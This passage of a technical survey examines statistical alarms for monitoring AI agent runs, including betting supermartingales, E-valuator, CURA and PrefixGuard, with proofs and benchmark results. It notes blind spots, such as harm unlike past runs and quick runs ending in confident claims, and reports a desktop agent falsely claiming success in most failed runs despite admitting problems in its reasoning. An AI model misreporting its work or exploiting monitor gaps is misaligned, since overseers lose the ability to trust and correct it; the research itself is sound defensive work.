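A score satisfies this condition if it equals the true probability of failure given everything seen so far. Calibration averaged over all steps doesn't guarantee this, because a judge can be right on average while overestimating the danger in one kind of run. Work on deployed prediction models faces the same problem. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how often production data exceed a threshold and raises an alarm when that happens significantly more often than before. Such an alarm is informative about the model's errors only to the extent that crossing the threshold correlates with making an error.

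### Steps that are risky for good reasons

The null hypothesis has to hold at every step, but competent agents take some steps that often fail. A coding agent, for example, runs tests to find out what is broken. If 30% of tests fail in a sound run, each test multiplies M_t by 2.1 on average under the bet above, and the alarm would typically stop the run after about 19 tests.

The operator can give such steps their own target α_s, so that the factor becomes 1 + λ_s(R_s − α_s). A web search might have a target of 5% and the first execution of new code a target of 30%. The operator may choose α_s after seeing which action the agent proposes, but has to fix it before seeing the result. Lowering the target after a failure breaks the bound, and raising it makes the failure count for less. High targets also limit how much evidence a failure can provide. On a step with a 30% target, no valid factor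 can exceed about 3.3, so an agent that fails mostly on such steps is hard to catch.

Some of this variation is harmless even without separate targets. If the bet size stays constant, the false-alarm bound holds as long as the *running average* of the expected losses is at most α at every step where the operator checks. For α = 8%, three steps with a 2% risk followed by one with a 25% risk meet this condition, since the average after the fourth step is 7.75%. If the 25% step comes first, they don't, because the average after that step is 25%. The bet must stay constant because a gambler who could bet only on the risky steps would profit from an acceptable run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines its null hypothesis through a running average, using the risk of a deployed model since monitoring began.

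### What the ToolChain-CRC experiments tested

The alarm is one part of ToolChain-CRC. The other is a rule for accepting or rejecting whole runs, which combines the step scores into

S = 1 − ∏_j (1 − score_j)

and accepts the run if S is below a threshold. This combined score is at least as high as the worst step score, and it also rises when many small risks pile up. Twenty steps with a score of 0.05 each give 0.64, so the rule is stricter with long runs. Since S never falls as steps are added, a run that crosses a fixed threshold halfway would also be above it at the end. The operator can therefore stop the run at the crossing without changing which runs the rule rejects.

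Opoku and Banahene use n calibration runs to set the threshold to the largest value for which (1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) is at most the target. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the probability that the new run fails and is accepted stays below the target, apart from a small error from testing only a grid of thresholds. When conditions change, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one and becomes stricter if few do.

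The paper's most realistic test is a "live" benchmark in which a program retrieves passages from SQuAD, sometimes calls a counting tool, checks whether the passage supports the answer, and then answers or intervenes. The tasks were harder in the second half. The target for accepted failures was 8%.

| Rule, on the harder half | Accepted failures | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
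| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

An intervention rate of 86% is high, but retrieval failed in 91.4% of these tasks, so at most 8.6% of the runs were good. A rule that always intervened would have no accepted failures, so it also matters how many good runs each rule accepted. Subtracting accepted failures from accepted runs gives about 8.1% of all runs for both rules, so the extra interventions fell almost entirely on bad runs. However, the percentages in the table are shares of all runs. Among the runs that ToolChain-CRC accepted, about 40% had still failed, which is far from what most people would understand by a risk of 8%.

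A milder experiment gives better evidence that scoring the whole run is useful. In a question-answering pipeline on SQuAD, the final-answer rule accepted failures in 12.2% of runs and intervened in 58.8%, while ToolChain-CRC accepted failures in 1.0% and intervened in 58.1%. A version of ToolChain-CRC without the adjustments for changing conditions did just as well with slightly fewer interventions, so the gain came from including the retrieval step in the score. The adjustments mattered much more on the live benchmark, where the version without them accepted failures in 22.9% of runs.

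None of these pipelines contains a language model. The tools are deterministic and the failures come from retrieval that the experimenters made harder, so the errors are simpler than those of a real agent. The results concern the acceptance rule. Opoku and Banahene report no false-alarm rate or detection delay for the supermartingale alarm on its own, so the support for it is mathematical.

### Learning what to bet on

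Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, tested a betting alarm on a language-model agent. They avoid the problem of the missing loss by betting on a signal that is always available during the run. After every step, a monitor produces X_t, which is 1 if any of several rules applies and 0 otherwise. Each rule combines simple conditions, such as "at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps" and "few failed tests recently". A language model proposed candidate conditions, and the team varied their thresholds and time windows to get 5,356 in total. The team then searched for the set of rules that best separated past successes from past failures.

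Their null hypothesis is that the run needs no intervention, which in the experiment means that the agent would have solved the task if left alone. On such runs, the running average of the monitor's expected value should stay below a reference level, which plays the role of α. The running statistic is

M_t = ∏_{s=1}^{t} exp(λX_s) / (1 − α + α·exp(λ)).

Because X_s is either 0 or 1, this is exactly the linear bet in another notation, with the bet size

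b = (exp(λ) − 1) / (1 − α + α·exp(λ)).

The denominator equals the expected value of the numerator when the monitor fires with probability α, so it avoids the looseness of a Hoeffding-style correction.

Chen and colleagues allow some successful runs to exceed the reference level. If a share ε of successful runs do, the false-alarm probability is at most ε + δ. Another theorem covers the errors from learning the rules and the reference level on the same runs. It requires past successful runs to be exchangeable with future successful runs, and past failed runs with future failed runs. The learned monitor must also change little when a few training runs change.

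They tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks, with an agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120, of which 22 had succeeded. With δ = 1%, the alarm stopped 29 of the 98 failures and 3 of the 22 successes, and saved 34% of the tokens. Of the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the alarm, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. About 91% of the stopped runs were failures, whereas stopping runs at random would give about 82%.

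The false-alarm rate of 13.6% is consistent with the 1% setting because the learning procedure let 10% of the successful training runs exceed their limit. With 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The theorem barely narrows this range because, with only 34 successful training runs, its closed-form bound on false stops is at least 34% of successes at 90% confidence, even if the learned monitor is perfectly stable.

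The learned monitor also fires often on good runs, so the reference level α is 0.78 and no valid factor can exceed 1/α, or about 1.28. One of the monitor's rules applies whenever the agent had made fewer than three edits by eight steps earlier, which is true at the start of every run. The bet that Chen and colleagues chose multiplies M_t by 1.065 when the monitor fires and by 0.768 when it doesn't. Even if the monitor fires on every step, M_t takes 73 steps to reach the line at 100, so the alarm can't stop a run before then, although the settings allow an alarm from step 50. A failed run in which the monitor fires on 88% of steps would take about 190 steps to stop. That may be acceptable for saving tokens on runs of several hundred steps, but it is far too slow to prevent harm.

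Two of the case studies reached the alarm threshold at step 73. In the first, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't there. In the second, the agent had already made the file permission changes the task required, and its run would have succeeded. The monitor had fired on every step of both runs, so their values of M_t were identical. One of the rules active in the second run counted tool errors from the first 20 steps. If that condition is true after step 20, it stays true for the rest of the run, so the same early errors can count as evidence at every later step. The expected value of X_t is then close to 1 even on a good run, far above the reference level. A smaller δ would have delayed this false alarm, but M_t would have kept growing for as long as the rule applied.

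## Comparing the run with past successes and failures

An alarm that bets against a fixed limit on step risk stops sound runs whenever good work looks risky. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, instead compares the current run's scores with those of past runs. It raises an alarm when the current scores look much more like those of a failed run than a successful one. The operator has to supply a few hundred finished runs with known outcomes, but doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

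The method's only input from the agent is the score that a second model, the verifier, gives the run after each step. The software package from Sadhuka and colleagues takes four columns of data: an identifier for the run, the step number, the verifier's score, and whether the run solved its task. Individual steps don't need labels, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. The December version also monitored chess games.

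### The density ratio

Let S_t be the verifier's score after step t, with high scores good, and let S_{1:t} be all the scores so far. Successful runs produce score sequences with some probability density p_succ, and failed runs produce them with another density p_fail. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so its scores come from p_succ. The running statistic is

M_t = p_fail(S_{1:t}) / p_succ(S_{1:t}).

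This is the likelihood ratio of the flag game, computed from scores instead of flags.

To see that M_t is a martingale on successful runs, split each density into the density of the earlier scores and the density of the new score given the earlier ones. On a successful run the new score s has density p_succ(s | past), so

E[M_t | past] = M_{t−1} · ∫ [p_fail(s | past) / p_succ(s | past)] · p_succ(s | past) ds = M_{t−1} · ∫ p_fail(s | past) ds = M_{t−1}.

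The last integral equals 1 because p_fail is a density. M_t starts at 1 and can't be negative, so by Ville's inequality, an alarm that triggers when M_t reaches 1/δ stops at most a fraction δ of successful runs.

The proof doesn't assume that the steps are independent. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same point about likelihood ratios in general. Suppose a verifier that gives a low score at step 4 always repeats it at step 5. The repetition is equally certain in failed and successful runs, so it leaves M_t unchanged. Treating the steps as independent would count the same low score twice.

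### Why the ratio is the best bet

Many other processes would also keep false alarms below δ. Sadhuka and colleagues choose the density ratio because it is log-optimal, meaning that on failed runs no other e-process has a higher average logarithm at any stopping time.

The reason is easiest to see for a single bet. Any rival bet is at best a ratio q/p_succ, where q is some other guess about the scores of failed runs. On failed runs its logarithm falls behind by an average of

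∫ p_fail(s) · log[p_fail(s)/q(s)] ds.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the true density. Ramdas and colleagues derive the optimality from this fact, known as Gibbs' inequality, and extend the result to every stopping time. In the flag game, guessing that bad runs have flags on 30% of steps when the true figure is 10% lowers the average growth of log M_t by 0.116 per step, which is more than the 0.021 that the best bet would gain.

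A log-optimal process has the highest average growth only among processes that use the same scores, so it can't make up for a weak verifier. And for an agent that takes three steps, the operator cares more about the chance of crossing the alarm threshold within those steps than about average growth.

### Estimating the ratio from finished runs

Nobody knows p_succ or p_fail, and estimating the density of a whole sequence of scores is hard. Bayes' rule replaces it with an easier problem:

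M_t = [P(failure | S_{1:t}) / P(success | S_{1:t})] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

The first factor comes from a classifier that predicts the outcome from the scores so far. The second is the prior odds, the number of successes per failure among the calibration runs. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step t, using only the runs that lasted at least t steps. They use logistic regression, a simple standard method. A different kind of classifier gave nearly the same results on the MATH dataset of mathematics problems.

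Suppose that 57% of past runs succeeded, so the prior odds of success are 1.33. If the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M_t is (0.8/0.2) × 1.33, or 5.3. M_t reaches a line at 20 only if that chance is about 6% or less. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, M_t reaches the same line when the chance falls to 31%.

A threshold on a calibrated score leaves out the prior odds. In the earlier toy example, where 99% of runs scored 0.005, that score gives an M_t of only 2, far below the 100 required for a 1% false-alarm level.

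The length of a run also counts as evidence. The classifier for step 10 is trained only on runs that reached that step, while the prior odds come from all runs. If failed runs tend to be longer, reaching step 10 raises M_t regardless of the scores.

### A threshold from the running maximum

The proof above applies only to the exact ratio. An estimated ratio is generally not a supermartingale. For example, M_t can rise from step 3 to step 4 on successful runs just because the classifiers for those steps make different errors. The guarantee for an alarm at 1/δ then no longer holds.

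This happened in the December version's tests on chess games, which often last more than 50 moves. When the chosen false-alarm level was low, the alarm at 1/δ produced more false alarms than that level allowed, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to estimation errors in long games. Schirmer and colleagues later found that it also exceeded its limit at levels of 5% and 10% for one of two models. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest the 1/δ line mainly for agents that may run for a very long time, but longer runs also give estimation errors more steps in which to cause a false alarm.

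For most uses, the recommended threshold comes from data. The operator splits the calibration runs in half, trains the classifiers on the first half, and computes M_t for every successful run in the second half. Because the alarm goes off exactly when a run's highest M_t passes the threshold, the operator records that maximum for each successful run and chooses a threshold that few of the maxima exceed.

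A threshold set at the value that exactly 5% of the maxima from 100 successful runs exceed would have about a 62% chance of stopping more than 5% of future successes, because the sample may happen to contain few high maxima. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) found the same problem in ordinary classifiers, where the naive threshold failed to keep the error rate below its limit.

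The remedy is to split the false-alarm level δ into two parts. The first, δ₁, is the share of successful runs that the alarm may stop. The second, δ₂, is the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a threshold that stops more than that. With n successful runs, the operator sorts the maxima from lowest to highest and uses the k-th, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − δ₁) ≥ k) ≤ δ₂.

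The threshold is too low only if the k-th maximum lies below the true (1 − δ₁)-quantile. This requires at least k of the n maxima to lie below the quantile, and each does so with probability at most 1 − δ₁. The chance that the threshold is too low is therefore at most the binomial probability. Including the chance that the sample gives too low a threshold, the total probability of stopping a successful run is at most δ₁ + δ₂ = δ.

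This proof works for any statistic computed from the scores, even a poor one, so the guarantee no longer depends on supermartingales. The density ratio affects only power. The bound still holds with checks after every step, but only for runs that resemble the calibration runs, including in length. Raising the agent's step limit gives M_t more chances to cross the threshold, so the operator has to calibrate again.

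Ties can also break the guarantee. A judge model that gives round-number scores may give many runs the same maximum. If 10% of successful runs share the highest value, the threshold for a 5% level will probably be that value, and an alarm that also goes off when a score equals the threshold would stop all 10%. The December algorithm stops a run when M_t equals the threshold, but the proof in the revision covers only runs that exceed it. Gao had to correct the same problem in his own study's alarm rule.

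### How many successful runs the threshold needs

If n is too small, even the highest recorded maximum may be too low to serve as a threshold. The rule has a solution only if (1 − δ₁)^n ≤ δ₂, or

n ≥ log δ₂ / log(1 − δ₁).

By default, the package assigns 90% of the false-alarm level to δ₁ and 10% to δ₂. A 5% level is split into 4.5% and 0.5%, and the formula requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the package sets the threshold to infinity and prints a warning. The alarm then never fires, which technically satisfies the bound on false alarms.

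| False-alarm level δ | Successful runs needed for the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 765 |
| 5% | 116 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 40% | 8 |

These successes all have to be in the half of the data reserved for the threshold, so the whole calibration set needs about twice as many successes. At a 5% level, an agent that succeeds on 57% of tasks needs about 410 finished runs, and one that succeeds on 10% needs about 2,300. The agents that fail most often, and so have the most failures for an alarm to catch, need the most runs to calibrate.

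The alarm can work with the minimum of 116 successes, but its threshold is then the highest maximum among them, so it stops a run only if the run looks worse than every one of those successes. On average it would stop about 0.9% of successful runs, although the operator was willing to lose 5%. With 500 successes the average rises to 2.2%. In both cases the alarm catches fewer failing runs than it could if it used the full 5%.

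Sadhuka and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set on MATH and report that even 100 runs were enough to control false alarms. But with the default settings, 100 runs would leave about 28 successes for setting the threshold, too few for the alarm to fire at a false-alarm limit of 10% or below. Gao uses the same sample-size formula with both parameters set to 5%, which requires at least 59 runs. One of his experiments had only 23 independent clean cases, too few even for a 10% limit, and he reports that the alarm abstained instead of giving a false-alarm rate of zero.

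*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) already applied this rule, using sorted calibration values to set a threshold on an estimated density ratio, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the same minimum sample size. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the rule to the maximum over a run, which lets the operator check every step.

The calibration is also hard to keep current, because once the alarm is in use, nobody learns whether the runs it stopped would have succeeded. To recalibrate, the operator has to let some runs continue past the alarm, which is reasonable for a maths problem but not for an agent that may be damaging a live system.

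### How well it works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools to answer questions, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step. The researchers calibrated E-valuator on 20% of the runs, tested it on the other 80%, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The verifiers were weak, with an AUROC (the measure of ranking), averaged over steps and runs, that ranged from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro's exam questions to 0.70 on MedQA's medical questions.

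The clearest comparison comes from HotpotQA, where an Aviary agent searches for answers to general-knowledge questions. The results below are for a false-alarm level of 40%.

| Alarm rule | Failed runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator with the calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with the randomised Ville line | 84% | 41% |
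| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The raw verifier catches slightly more failures than E-valuator but stops almost twice as many successful runs. The calibrated threshold on the verifier score is a fairer comparison, because it has the same guarantee as E-valuator and differs only in the statistic. It stops far fewer successful runs than the guarantee allows, perhaps because many runs share the same score, so the two rows don't compare the rules at equal false-alarm rates. As a rough correction, if this rule stopped further runs at random until it matched E-valuator in stopping 31% of successful runs, it would catch about 50% of failures, still well below E-valuator's 78%. Learning from the whole sequence of scores therefore adds power here.

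E-valuator was also faster than the calibrated verifier score, detecting failed runs within 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3.

The third row uses the random line of Ramdas and Manole, which allows extra alarms at the end of a run. It uses the same estimated ratio, so its 84% doesn't come from better evidence. It slightly exceeded its false-alarm limit on HotpotQA and also failed to control false alarms on MMLU-Pro and on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. An exact supermartingale would have kept to the limit, apart from chance variation in the test.

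The ordinary line at 1/δ is very cautious when runs are short. In the December version, at a level of 50%, it stopped only 4.5% of successful runs on MedQA, where runs averaged 2.4 steps, and 21% on HotpotQA, where they averaged 4.7. On HotpotQA it caught 62% of failures, while the calibrated threshold caught 81% and stopped 48% of successes. The calibrated threshold can be lower because these agents stop after a few steps, much as a fixed horizon allowed a lower line in the flag game.

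A false-alarm level of 40% is very high for practical use. In 1,000 runs, half of them failures, the HotpotQA alarm would stop 390 of the 500 failures but also 155 of the 500 successes. That may be tolerable when an alarm only triggers a quick retry, but few operators would accept it if each alarm called in a human or ended an hour of work. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* uses false-alarm limits of 5% to 20%. At 20%, its best monitors that rely only on observable behaviour caught about 44% of failures on each of two web-browsing benchmarks, even with the threshold chosen after seeing the results. The tasks and agents differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests how many failures a monitor can still catch under stricter limits.

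The savings on MATH are also modest. Sadhuka and colleagues ended each run at the alarm and counted the tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates. With E-valuator, the agent used 84% of the tokens and solved 49% of the problems, compared with 57% without an alarm. An operator who skipped 16% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and still solve about 48%. In the December version, alarms based on raw or recalibrated verifier scores did worse than random skipping. Each used over 95% of the tokens to keep 86% of the original accuracy, because they usually stopped a failing run after most of it was over.

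### Alarms after the first action

On MATH, many alarms come right after the agent's first action. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first action is important for success. But the verifier's first score may mostly reflect how hard the problem is, in which case the alarm predicts which problems the agent can't solve rather than detecting a mistake. Either explanation is consistent with the null hypothesis, which concerns only the final answer. However, an alarm after one step tests only a single score, so its success is little evidence that the method can follow a run over time. On MMLU-Pro, more of the alarms come later.

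Longer tasks may not offer such early clues. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 assessed the risk of failure while another model, GLM-4.7, worked through BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Halfway through the runs, these assessments predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, as good as most of the verifiers in the E-valuator experiments. The agent's own stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56 at that point and 0.93 by the end, so an alarm based on it would get most of its information too late to stop a run early.

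### From wrong answers to unsafe actions

The method could also detect unsafe runs, because its mathematics is not specific to wrong answers. Sadhuka and colleagues leave this extension to future work. The operator would label calibration runs by whether they were harmless instead of whether they were correct, and the null hypothesis would be that the monitored run will do no harm.

The sample-size rule would then be easy to satisfy, because it counts only runs for which the null hypothesis is true. These are the harmless runs, which are plentiful. The classifiers would be harder to train, since they also need examples of harmful runs. With ten such examples, the bound on false alarms would still hold, but the estimated ratio could be so poor that the alarm misses almost all harmful runs. The operator would also have too few harmful runs left to test whether it does.

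M_t can also miss new kinds of harm, because it only measures whether a run looks more like past harmful runs or past harmless ones. A sequence of scores that is rare among harmless runs but even rarer among harmful ones lowers M_t. M_t could therefore fall at every step while an agent does damage in a way no past run did.

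## Learned failure predictors with thresholds set from completed runs

The proof behind E-valuator's calibrated threshold holds for any statistic, so an operator can replace the density ratio with a failure predictor and set a threshold that few past successful runs exceeded. The predictor can be a neural network, a running total of warning signs or a judge model's raw score.

The main argument for this approach is that it has more power. Ville's line is usually higher than it needs to be, as in the flag game, while a threshold set from completed runs is based on how high the statistic climbs on good runs. The designer can also choose a statistic that responds faster than a gambler's money to trouble that starts late in a run. But the bound covers only future runs that resemble the completed ones.

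### Certifying a threshold

The simplest method needs n successful runs that played no part in training the predictor. The operator records the highest risk score in each run and sorts these maxima. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the others, its own maximum is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. A threshold at the k-th lowest maximum, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

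therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below δ. Statisticians call this split conformal calibration. At a 5% level it works with as few as 19 successful runs. However, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low.

Learn-then-test limits the chance of such an unlucky threshold. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, use it for an alarm on agents that operate a desktop computer. As in E-valuator, δ₁ is the share of successful runs that the alarm may stop, and δ₂ is the chance of a threshold that stops more. The operator lists candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the calibration runs. For each candidate, the hypothesis to reject is that the alarm would stop more than δ₁ of successful runs. If K of the n calibration runs would set off the alarm,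 the candidate passes when

P(Binomial(n, δ₁) ≤ K) ≤ δ₂.

The operator tests the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. If the highest candidate fails, there is no certified threshold.

The operator tests the candidates in a fixed order, so the usual correction for testing many of them is unnecessary. The operator can end up with a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above δ₁ only if the first such candidate on the list passes, because the search stops at the first failure. The chance that this candidate passes is at most δ₂.

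With 100 successful runs, δ₁ = 10% and δ₂ = 5%, a threshold passes if at most 4 runs would set off the alarm. Split conformal calibration at 10% would allow 9. For a single threshold, learn-then-test gives the same threshold as E-valuator's sorted maxima, to within the gap between neighboring candidates. But the proof for learn-then-test doesn't require the false-alarm rate to rise steadily along the list of candidates, so each candidate could also be a combination of settings, such as a threshold and a minimum number of steps.

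### An alarm for computer-use agents

Kumar and colleagues tested their alarm on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer, with a limit of 100 steps per task. The agent solved 290 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures it ended by claiming success, and it never used its tool for declaring failure. In its reasoning, the agent often acknowledged problems that it left out of its final report. For example, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" during a failed run that it ended by claiming success.

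The monitor uses only what an outside observer can record, including the agent's written reasoning but nothing from inside the model. One signal counts phrases that announce a change of plan, such as "different approach" or "not working". A related signal, the say-do gap, occurs when the agent announces a change but then repeats one of its last three actions. Others measure how many tokens a step uses, how unusual its timing and screen changes are, and whether the agent keeps returning to earlier screens. The live alarm uses six of the signals but not the say-do gap, which contributes only to a score for the whole run.

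After each step, the monitor expresses each signal in standard deviations from its average on successful runs and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a high total S_t means risk. The running statistic is a CUSUM, a classic tool for detecting changes:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5), with W_0 = 0.

On an ordinary step of a good run, S_t is near 0 and W_t drifts down. W_t can't fall below 0, so a long clean start doesn't build up a deficit, and trouble at step 60 can raise W_t as quickly as at step 1. But W_t isn't a supermartingale. On an endless good run it would eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the bound depends on the limit on run length.

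The live alarm also needs no failed runs, because Kumar and colleagues fit its models of normal behaviour on one set of successful runs and choose the threshold on another. This helps with rare harms, where E-valuator's classifiers would have few examples to learn from. However, a model of normal behaviour can't learn which departures from normal are dangerous.

The table gives the share of failed runs caught at three values of δ₁, with δ₂ at 5%. The two simpler alarms, one based on tokens alone and one that stops every run at a fixed step, use the same calibration method.

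| Allowed share of successes stopped | Six signals | Tokens only | Fixed step | Median lead, six signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% | 19 steps |

Lead is the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run. These figures come from runs that also helped set the thresholds. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly set aside runs for testing, the six-signal alarm caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures at false-alarm rates of 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%.

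Much of this power comes from the length of the runs. At the 10% level, stopping every run at step 40 catches a third of the failures. At the 5% level, the six signals catch 20 of the 71 failures and the token count catches 19. Run length also explains the long lead. The median failed run lasted only 23 steps, so an alarm that typically sounds 31 steps before the end must be catching mainly the long ones. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, 2 of 9 in the browser, and none of the 5 in the media player and the word processor. The missed runs tended to end quickly with a confident claim of success. In one document task, the agent carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual.

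Some failures can be avoided before the agent starts work. A separate stage, the gate, inspects the computer and decides whether the task is possible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The agent falsely claimed success on the other seven. In four of them, it correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but it had instructions not to second-guess the gate. The gate is also less passive than a check should be, because it has tools that can change the computer. In one run it left a temporary file on the desktop.

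### The comparison with a betting martingale

Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm with Ville's line on the same data. For each step it computes a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of steps from successful runs that look at least as unusual. On a good run these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets that they will be small. For example, the payoff

S_t = 1 / (2√p_t)

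averages exactly 1 when p_t is uniform, and a step with p_t = 0.01 multiplies the money by 5.

At a 10% level, this alarm stopped 9.7% of successful runs, while the CUSUM alarm stopped 6.6%. This alarm sounded earlier than the CUSUM alarm but caught fewer failures, though Kumar and colleagues don't say how many.

This is weak evidence about thresholds, because the two alarms also use different statistics. The supermartingale may also not be a valid one, since its p-values must be uniform *given the earlier steps*, and steps in one run tend to resemble each other. If an application is slow throughout a good run, every step looks unusual and the statistic keeps growing. The false-alarm rate may be a sign of this problem, because it is just below the limit and Ville's line usually keeps it well below.

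### Four thresholds on the same scores

Schirmer and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by giving every monitor the same scores and calibration data. Two of the four monitors are versions of E-valuator, one with Ville's line and one with the calibrated threshold. The other two skip the density ratio and raise an alarm when the raw score falls below a single fixed threshold. One sets this threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within its limit on average over calibration sets, and the other sets it to keep the rate within the limit for most calibration sets.

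The first test used solutions to MATH problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A process-reward model scored each step. At low false-alarm levels, E-valuator with Ville's line caught the most wrong solutions, but on Mistral part of its lead came from exceeding its false-alarm limits. The calibrated version kept to its limits on both models and caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter of the two single thresholds.

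The single thresholds stopped wrong solutions about halfway through on average, considerably earlier than both versions of E-valuator. This gap may overstate the difference in speed, because each monitor's average covers only the wrong solutions it caught. A monitor that also catches the hard cases, where the error shows up late, will look slower.

The other two tests were about harmful output. The calibrated version of E-valuator had the highest power on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, while the single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, whose classifier judges harm word by word. All four monitors stayed within their limits on both datasets, and the single thresholds again gave the earliest alarms.

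These results seem to conflict with E-valuator's test on HotpotQA, where the calibrated density ratio caught far more failures than a calibrated threshold on the raw score. The quality of the scores may explain the difference. The HotpotQA scores came from a general judge model and were weak, so combining them over several steps helped. A process-reward model is trained to find the step where a solution goes wrong, and a solution with a mathematical error usually stays wrong, so a single low score can be enough.

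A single threshold can also guarantee a limit on the share of failures missed, which Ville's inequality can't. The operator calibrates on failed runs instead of successful ones and chooses the strictest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on MATH, and the miss rate stayed within its limit. The method doesn't control the false-alarm rate, which depends on the scores and was high when the permitted miss rate was low. That trade-off may be right for an agent that could do serious damage, but calibration requires enough examples of damaging runs.

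None of these tests involved an agent using tools. MATH solutions and chats are much shorter than a long software task, and a wrong step in a proof is easier to recognise than a mistake in a web search.

### How early a failing run can be recognised

No threshold can catch a failure before the run shows some sign of it. *PrefixGuard* expresses this as a mathematical limit. Its monitor is a small neural network that scores the run after every step. The first version trained it to recognise the end of a failed run, labelling a partial run positive if it would end in failure within three more steps.

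Suppose that only a fraction π of the positive partial runs contain visible evidence, while the rest look exactly like negative ones. Let r be the share of all partial runs that are positive. The best possible monitor puts every visible positive at the top of its ranking, but it can only order the hidden ones at random among the negatives. When it has gone through a fraction u of that mixture, it has flagged r(π + (1 − π)u) true positives and (1 − r)u false ones, as shares of all partial runs. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is then

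(rπ + r(1 − π)u) / (rπ + (1 − πr)u).

Averaging precision over all levels of recall gives the AUPRC, a measure of ranking on which random guessing scores r. The visible positives contribute π, and integrating the precision over the hidden ones gives the limit

AUPRC ≤ π + r(1 − π)²/(1 − πr) + [rπ(1 − π)(1 − r)/(1 − πr)²] · ln(1/(πr)).

On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, r was 36% because the runs were short. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, it was 7%. If half of the positive partial runs were hidden, the best possible score would be 0.76 on WebArena and 0.58 on TerminalBench. The monitor scored 0.90 on WebArena and 0.56 on TerminalBench, so at least 78% of the positives were visible on WebArena and at least 48% on TerminalBench.

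The limit applies to ranking, and good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. With false alarms capped at 10% on the calibration runs, *PrefixGuard* caught only 28.7% of failed WebArena runs, and only 0.7% before the last few steps. On TerminalBench, where its AUPRC was much lower, it caught 96.5% of failed runs, and 17.8% before the last few steps.

The training target explains some of the late alarms. A partial run that will clearly fail but has ten steps left is labeled negative, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm. The revised version of *PrefixGuard* also trained monitors to predict the final outcome from any point in the run. The table shows the share of failures caught before the last step at a 10% level. The share of the run left is an average over all failed runs, with missed ones counted as zero.

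| Benchmark | Caught, trained on last steps | Share of run left | Caught, trained on outcome | Share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (tool-based dialogue) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

A monitor trained on the outcome raises alarms far earlier but sometimes misses more failures. However, all 89 TerminalBench tasks appear in both the training and the test runs, so the monitor was trained on other attempts at the same tasks. The runs also come from 31 models of varying ability. An early alarm may therefore reflect a hard task, as E-valuator's first-step alarms on MATH may, or a weak model.

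Kumar and colleagues could rank the desktop agent's runs by risk of failure with an AUROC of 0.69 before the first action, mainly using how much effort the gate had spent. Adding the plan raised the AUROC to 0.74, the first 15 steps to 0.81, and the complete run to 0.84. Such early predictions can save computation, but they are less useful for preventing harm because an agent can do damage on a task that is easy for it.

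The revised monitor uses split conformal calibration, and its results illustrate that method's weaker guarantee. On τ²-Bench it exceeded the 10% false-alarm limit at every setting, with average rates between 10.8% and 13.1%. This could be due to chance, because every setting used the same 718 successful calibration runs and the same test runs, so one unlucky split would affect them all. Learn-then-test with δ₂ = 5% would have allowed about 58 alarms on those calibration runs instead of 70.

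### Scoring an action before the agent executes it

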